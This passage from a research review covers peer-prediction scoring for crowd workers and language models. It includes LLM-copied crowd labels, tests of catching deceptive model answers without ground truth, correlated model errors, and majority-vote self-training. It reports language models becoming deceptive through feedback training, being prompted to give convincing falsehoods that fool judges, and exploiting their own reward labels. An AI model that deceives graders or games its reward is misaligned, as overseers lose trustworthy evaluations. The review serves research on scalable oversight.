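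The theorem proves only that every method has at least one such setting. If content produced more agreement than names did, and by enough to make up for the effort, honesty would still be the best strategy. But the designer would have to know that in advance, and these methods are meant for designers who don't know how the signals behave.

### Spot checks against peer scoring

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown then ask whether a designer who can check some answers should use peers at all. In peer grading, a teaching assistant can mark a few of the essays. The instructor can reward students for agreeing with the assistant on those essays and give a fixed reward for the rest, or use the assistant's marks on those essays and peer scoring on the rest. The second scheme uses more information, so one might expect it to need fewer checks.

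Suppose half of the sites are porn. Careful workers are right 90% of the time, and the effort of checking each site is equivalent to losing 0.1 points. Everyone can also see, without effort, a cue unrelated to the site's content, such as whether its name has an even number of letters. When the company's intern checks a site, the worker earns a point for matching the intern's label.

- *Checks and fixed pay.* Care raises a worker's chance of matching the intern from 50% to 90%. This is worth 0.4 points on a checked site, so the company has to check 25% of the sites to make up for the effort.
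- *Checks and peer scoring.* On unchecked sites, a worker earns a point for matching a peer. Careful workers match each other on 82% of these sites, but workers who all use the cue match on every one. The company has to check 48% of the sites before the workers would all be better off being careful.

With fixed pay, each worker also does best by being careful, whatever the others do. With peer scoring, checking 48% of the sites only makes careful work the better-paid of two equilibria, and the company would have to check 67% to eliminate the other.

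Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that peer scoring never reduces the number of checks needed if, with no checks and no cost of effort, reporting an uninformative cue is an equilibrium that pays everyone more than honesty. They show that methods from a dozen papers, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's method and correlated agreement, satisfy this condition when everyone sees exactly the same cue.

The comparison assumes the designer wants to rule out the bad equilibrium. If workers already expect each other to be careful, the second scheme works in this example without any checks. A careful worker matches her peers on 82% of sites, while a worker who uses the cue matches them on 50%. Being careful therefore earns her 0.32 more points, which outweighs the effort, valued at 0.1 points. A designer who trusts his workers to be careful from the start may still find peer scoring cheaper.

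Xu and colleagues object to the theorem's premises, including the assumption that the payment for a checked answer stays the same however often answers are checked. A designer who checks less often can pay more for each checked answer. Paying more greatly reduces the number of checks needed, but fixed pay still needs fewer than peer scoring. If the company pays ten points for matching the intern, it has to check 2.5% of the sites with fixed pay and 6.7% with peer scoring.

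They also object that the condition nearly assumes the conclusion. If the cue pays better than honesty even when answering carefully takes no effort, peer scoring already undermines the designer's goal, so its failure to help is unsurprising. Peer scoring does much better in their simulations, which use error rates estimated from real crowd workers and pay people according to their rank. When workers answer carefully 60% of the time, simple agreement motivates them more cheaply than checking 60% of tasks would, and correlated agreement does slightly worse than checking half of them.

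But the simulated workers who make no effort answer independently at random. The simulations show that peer scoring can motivate effort in that case, but they don't test the one Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown had in mind, where such workers agree on a cue. Xu and colleagues accept that agreement on easy-to-judge cues remains a strong criticism. Their example is people who rate a chatbot's answers, since it is much easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

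### Copied answers from language models

Language models have given crowd workers a cue that is easy to get, widely shared and often accurate. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarizing task. Two workers who copy the same model will agree more than two who do the work themselves.

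Zhang and colleagues propose that the company also label the questions with a language model, then apply correlated agreement separately to each group of questions that the model gave the same label. Suppose that half of the sites are porn, and that the model and the honest workers are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Under the ordinary method, two workers who copy the model's labels would score 0.50 and two honest workers would score 0.18. Among sites that the model labels "porn", the copiers always say "porn", whether they are looking at the same site or different ones, so their score falls to zero. The honest workers still score 0.12.

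The company's labels give full protection only if they account for everything that copied answers have in common with each other and with the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition with five language models on two kinds of task: judging whether online comments are hateful, offensive or toxic, and choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The condition did not hold even when the company and the workers used the same model. The model's answers varied from one run to the next, and the copies were still correlated after the adjustment.

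A weaker condition did hold when the company used the same model as the workers. After the adjustment, two workers' own answers had more in common than two copied answers did, or than one copied answer and one worker's own. This is enough to deal with workers who copy or guess on some questions and are honest on the rest. The condition doesn't stop someone who does the work and then combines her own answer with the model's.

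Zhang and colleagues tested whether the scores could identify cheaters by replacing some real workers with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen real worker outscores a randomly chosen cheater.

| Task | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement, adjusted for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
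| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Better chatbot answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The adjustment made little difference for the comments but a large difference for the chatbot answers. Before the adjustment, GPT-4's labels for the chatbot answers had more in common with a person's labels than two experts' labels had with each other, so a labeler who copied GPT-4 would have been rewarded more than an expert.

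These results may overstate how well the method would work today. The other four models were GPT-3.5 and three small open models. Workers can now copy from much better models, and the company has to guess which ones they use. But some of the "real" workers may have been cheating, which would make the method look worse than it is.

### Coordinated accounts and hidden payment rules

Replication Markets, the project that awarded prizes based on surrogate scores, encountered coordinated accounts. The proof behind those scores shows that one agent can't gain by changing her own strategy, provided her errors are independent of her peers'. It doesn't cover a group that shares answers or one person with many accounts.

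Suppose each question has two equally common answers, honest forecasters are right 80% of the time, and a group of accounts all submit the same random answers. If the group controls 20% of the accounts, its members match a randomly chosen peer 60% of the time and honest forecasters do so 64% of the time. If it controls 30%, its members match 65% of the time and honest forecasters 63%. The larger group outscores honest forecasters without knowing anything about the questions, and each new account it opens raises the match rate of its other accounts.

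Most experiments can't show how often people would coordinate this way, because the researchers conceal the payment rule. Lehmann found that researchers studying the Bayesian truth serum usually just tell participants that honest answers will earn them the most. He calls this the "intimidation method" and notes that it would work equally well if the researchers calculated no scores, as long as participants believed them.

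Telling people that honesty will pay best seems to make their answers more honest. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people deciding about real donations gave away 44% of their earnings. Those who were only asked what they would give said 77%, but those told that honesty would pay best said 47%. In an experiment by Barrage and Lee, 40% of participants voted to donate when the vote was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. Telling participants that honesty would pay best lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

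Lehmann also describes two trials in which researchers explained the basic features of a related method, the peer truth serum, to students grading each other's work and to online workers answering questions about themselves. The answers improved slightly but significantly in both, although it isn't clear whether the participants understood the method well enough to look for a way around it.

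## Language models scored against other language models

A payment rule can change people's answers only if they understand it or at least believe what they are told about it. With a language model, the developer can use the score as the reward in training, which makes high-scoring answers more common whether or not the model understands the rule. Peer prediction therefore appeals to developers who need to grade answers that people can't grade cheaply or reliably.

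In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 737 questions that required written answers. Having lawyers grade all 11,055 answers was impractical, so two language models, one of them among the 15 being tested, compared each answer with an expert's. Models that kept more closely to the question tended to be less correct (a rank correlation of -0.46), so a reader who isn't a lawyer could easily trust the wrong ones.

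*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) considers models that outperform every available grader, so experts cannot be counted on to write the correct answers. In training, such a model may learn to convince the grader instead of being right. The paper cites MisleadLM, which became deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback.

### Predicting one model's answer from another's

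Qiu and colleagues adapt a mechanism by Schoenebeck and Yu. It works as follows.

1. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question separately.
2. The designer picks one participant as the *source*, whose answer he wants to score, and another as the *target*.
3. A separate model, the *expert*, reads the question, and the designer calculates the probability it assigns to the target's actual answer.
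4. The expert then reads the source's answer too, and the designer calculates the probability again.
5. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability divided by the first.
6. The designer repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and averages each participant's scores as a source.

If the expert gives the target's answer a 25% chance at first and 60% after reading the source's answer, the source earns 0.88. If the probability instead falls to 10%, the source loses 0.92. The designer includes three earlier questions with both participants' answers to show the expert how the two usually answer. The prompt calls the participants Alice and Bob and describes them as two students who work independently.

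This method is close to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's with a logarithmic scoring rule. In theirs, the designer had to know the joint distribution of the signals to turn a report into a forecast, whereas here the expert makes the forecast. This method can also score long answers, which never match word for word. The answers in the experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and mostly reasoning, so the reasoning affects the score far more than the conclusion. Two models that phrase their reasoning alike may therefore raise each other's scores even if both are wrong.

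### What the theorem means by honesty

The main theorem assumes that each participant has a "personal answer", and that all participants and experts know the joint distribution of these answers. If the experts predict honestly and the other participants report their personal answers, a participant can't gain by reporting anything other than their own. No other equilibrium gives a higher reward, although one in which everyone swaps the labels gives the same reward.

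The proof relies on *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about another. An honest participant's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the others', and no rule for altering its answer can increase this mutual information.

A participant is honest in this sense if it reports its own answer, right or wrong. The correct answer doesn't appear in the theorem. When Qiu and colleagues explain one of their assumptions, they consider that Alice and Bob might both answer D because both found the truth or by coincidence. Alice and Bob might also share a misconception, which would be rewarded just as the truth would. In the earlier example of two agents who are each right on 70% of yes/no questions, each would score 0.01 with an ideal expert if their errors were independent and 0.18 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. A participant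 that is always right would score only 0.08 when paired with either of them.

Mutual information is also symmetric, so with an ideal expert, two participants would earn the same score on average, however much better one of them was. Qiu and colleagues' argument that a well-informed source can help the expert predict a poorly informed target, but not the reverse, therefore doesn't hold for an ideal expert. Any gap between two participants' scores must come from imperfections in the expert's predictions, which the theorem doesn't cover. With three or more participants, the one whose answers have most in common with the rest scores highest.

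A second theorem drops the assumption that everyone knows the same joint distribution. Honesty is still approximately optimal if there are enough participants and experts, with beliefs drawn independently from one population. Suppose the questions have four options and everyone gives each option at least a 1% chance. To guarantee with 95% confidence that no participant gains more than 0.1 by lying, the formula requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

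### Catching deceptive answers

The researchers collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, from mathematics to law, and used the known answers only to check the results. In the training experiment, they first made Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To try to repair it, they had four copies of Llama answer each question, one of them instructed to deceive, and had an expert model about 60 times smaller score the answers. They then took 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers and trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring ones.

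Training on peer scores restored most of the accuracy lost to deliberate damage. It also worked better than training on grades from a judge, a model that reads each answer and marks it from 1 to 10, even though the judge had 7 billion parameters and the expert only 135 million. But the same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the experiment doesn't show that peer scores can make a normal model more truthful.

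Other tests measured whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. The participants were copies of one model, some prompted to answer honestly and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size.

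Qiu and colleagues suggest that weak experts do well because they depend more on the source. A strong expert that already gives the target's answer an 85% chance can award at most 0.16, however helpful the source is. But an expert's size doesn't reliably predict its performance. In one experiment, they paired an honest copy of each of six models with a deceptive copy and counted how often the honest copy scored higher, which would be 50% of the time by chance.

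| Expert | Average over six models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 360 million parameters | 70% | 54%, 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 73% | 67%, 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 72% | 58%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 58% | 44%, 70% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74% | 66%, 81% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 62% | 53%, 67% |

The best expert was one of the two largest. The worst, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, usually preferred the deceptive copy when the participants were copies of the larger 7-billion-parameter model.

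The result also depends on how many participants deceive. With Mistral as the expert and four copies of Llama as participants, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest ones whenever they made up at least half of the group. With the small SmolLM expert, the honest copies generally still scored higher, and results were mixed only when three of the four copies were deceptive.

### Honest answers and correct answers

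To test whether the scores also reflect quality, Qiu and colleagues compared three Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using Mistral as the expert. They used size as a proxy for quality because the score covers the reasoning as well as the conclusion, and they assumed that larger models in the same family reason better. The larger models tended to score higher across the 85 domains.

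The correlation between a model's average score in a domain and its accuracy there was 0.50 overall. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and -0.56 in general knowledge, where models with higher scores tended to be less accurate.

The link is weaker for individual answers. The next table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

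| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | -0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | -0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | -0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | -0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues attribute the low figures to comparing a continuous score with a yes/no label, which they say gives a low correlation even when the score separates right from wrong perfectly. This explains only part of the shortfall. If the scores were normally distributed, with every answer in the top half correct and every answer in the bottom half wrong, the correlation would be 0.80. It also doesn't explain why the largest expert gave higher scores to wrong answers than to correct ones.

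A developer with a good 7-billion-parameter judge would therefore do better to use it on models of this size. Peer prediction is more useful when every available judge is weak, but the developer still has to choose an expert. The researchers recommend testing candidates on a small set of tasks with known answers, so the method still relies on some ground truth.

### How often models make the same mistake

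A score based on what models have in common is more informative about the truth if the models rarely share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share mistakes on two public sets of multiple-choice results. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

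| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models pick wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

All the HuggingFace pairs and 97.5% of the Helm pairs exceeded the chance level. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well resumes suited job descriptions, for 1,800 combinations of the two. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of these combinations by hand and treated their own ratings as correct. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

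Some of the agreement arises because certain wrong options are more tempting than others. If two unrelated models both miss a question, and each chooses among three wrong options with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, they choose the same one 54% of the time. But agreement on a wrong option distorts a peer-based score whatever the cause.

More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. On Helm, the fitted agreement rate for two models from different companies is 60% if both have average accuracy and 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. Models from the same company or with the same architecture also had more errors in common. Developers can't expect models to make independent errors just because they come from different companies, and the problem seems to get worse as models improve.

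Newer models show a similar pattern. Manrique and colleagues gave 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. The models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers give no chance level, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the pairwise ones above.

The majority answer of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The majority did better than 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was about 75%, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained by following it, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help. The gain would have been much larger if the models' errors had been independent, because the majority of 15 independent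 models that are each right 75% of the time would be right on about 98% of questions.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models votes from 28 language models on four tasks. It lets the dependence between votes differ between good and bad cases, much as e+ and e- differ, and uses that dependence to choose how many votes the committee should require for approval. Measuring the dependence requires cases with known answers.

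### Whether the reported gains survive the overlap

A judge, like any peer, marks a model's mistakes as correct if it shares them. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on real data, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Their judge serves as a peer because it answers each question itself and the designer compares its answers with the model's.

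A judge that instead reads a proposed answer may have a similar weakness. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested twelve models and found that they accept a wrong answer more readily if they were already likely to make that mistake. When solving some logic problems, models adopted a proposed answer 93% to 100% of the time even though they had correctly rejected it when asked to check it.

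Peer prediction with a separate expert doesn't require the expert to know the right answer, but it still rewards whatever the participants have in common. To address the objection that their method simply rewards similarity to an honest majority, Qiu and colleagues repeated the deception tests with participants from three model families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. Small experts still did well, including in a further test on MisleadLM. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on all the participants being copies of one model, or on most of them being honest.

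These results don't show that the method can cope with shared mistakes. Two honest models that share a misconception give similar answers, which may even make them easier to distinguish from a model that invents falsehoods. The method could therefore detect deception despite the overlap that Kim and colleagues measured. The weak correlations with correctness suggest that it is much less help to a developer who wants to know which of two honest models is right. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover only a participant that deceives on its own, and that protecting against collusion needs more research.

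### Training a model on its own majority answer

Developers can also reward agreement without a separate expert. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, or TTRL, a model answers each question many times, and the developer treats the most common answer as correct. Training then rewards every response that gives it. The peers are all samples from one model, so if its most likely answer is wrong, the samples share that mistake.

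Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a majority-vote label can be wrong. The majority answer in a small sample may differ from the model's most likely answer, which more samples will fix. Or the model's most likely answer may be wrong, in which case more samples make the vote more likely to choose that wrong answer.

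Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and another wrong answer 25%. The label will usually be the 40% answer. Rewarding that answer makes it more common, and so more likely to be the label next time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward eventually makes the model give its most likely answer every time. In the example, accuracy on the question would fall from 35% to zero, though it would rise to 100% if the 40% answer were right.

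*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of one model's majority answer on 500 mathematics problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, even the model's average single answer was more accurate than its majority answer had been before. If each question were separate, training could not have raised the model's accuracy above that of its original majority answers.

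### When wrong labels cancel out

Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the way each training step combines the adjustments from many questions and applies them to one set of parameters. In the batches they measured, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one batch, the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 questions whose majority label was wrong.

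Wrong labels do little harm if their effects on the update point in unrelated directions. A hundred unrelated errors of equal size add up to only about ten times one error, rather than the hundred times they would reach if they all pointed the same way. The useful part of the update does point in a common direction, so it grows faster than the unrelated errors as the batch gets larger.

Random errors are the simplest case, and they cancel much as they do in the peer loss. If the developer flips each reward of 0 or 1 with probability ε, the expected update is the correct one multiplied by 1 - 2ε. This factor equals 1 - e+ - e- when both error rates are ε. If ε is below one half, the model learns in the same direction but more slowly.

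Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct rewards in two ways. They flipped some at random and others by a rule based on response length, which made the errors favour the same kind of response on every question. The table shows how closely the resulting update matched the correct one. A value of 1 means the same direction, and estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
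|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | -0.13 |

In the same test, majority labels made 7.5% of the rewards wrong, but the update still matched the correct one at 0.997. In all five models examined, the errors from majority labels were about as unrelated from one question to the next as random rewards would be.

Although the individual updates were good, majority labels didn't improve the model as much as correct labels did. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of label. The accuracy of a single answer rose by 24 points with majority labels and by 26 with correct ones. The accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority labels, but to 84.5% with correct ones. Majority labels mainly taught the model to give on the first try the answer it would otherwise have reached by voting.

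The original majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. Training on other problems corrected 13 of these, about three times as many as chance would explain. But the training runs were short, and Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

### When training collapses

Models trained on rewards derived from their own answers can improve early in training and then collapse, according to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), citing work by Shafayat and others, describes the same pattern for majority votes and attributes it to models learning to exploit their own labels.

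Agreement that rises faster than accuracy justifies is one warning sign. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on problems from a difficult mathematics competition. The share of responses that gave the majority answer grew significantly faster when the model trained on majority labels than when it trained on correct ones. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder benchmarks.

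Several methods try to prevent collapse by relying less on the vote when it is close. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead. *RESTRAIN* (2025) gives less weight to questions on which the model's answers disagree. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates on such questions, and their method matched or beat the strongest existing one in 24 of 30 tests. These methods address votes that might change if the model answered again, but they don't help when nearly all the samples agree on a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues say that such errors generally can't be identified without outside information. *Tool Verification* adds outside information by giving more weight to answers that pass a check with an external tool.

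The choice of questions also matters, but the advice conflicts. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* finds that small datasets prevent collapse. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh, varied questions because they expect errors to accumulate when the model sees the same questions repeatedly. They also found that labels must come from the current version of the model, since labels from the original version were nearly as accurate but much less useful.

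They expect majority labels to fail where the same kind of error recurs across many questions, as with widespread misconceptions. In a possible example from the Colombian law benchmark, the models systematically missed questions whose correct answer was "both" or "none of the above" and chose a specific, plausible option instead. If a developer trained a model on the majority's answers to many such questions, the errors would reinforce one another, and the model would learn to avoid "both" and "none of the above" even when they were right.
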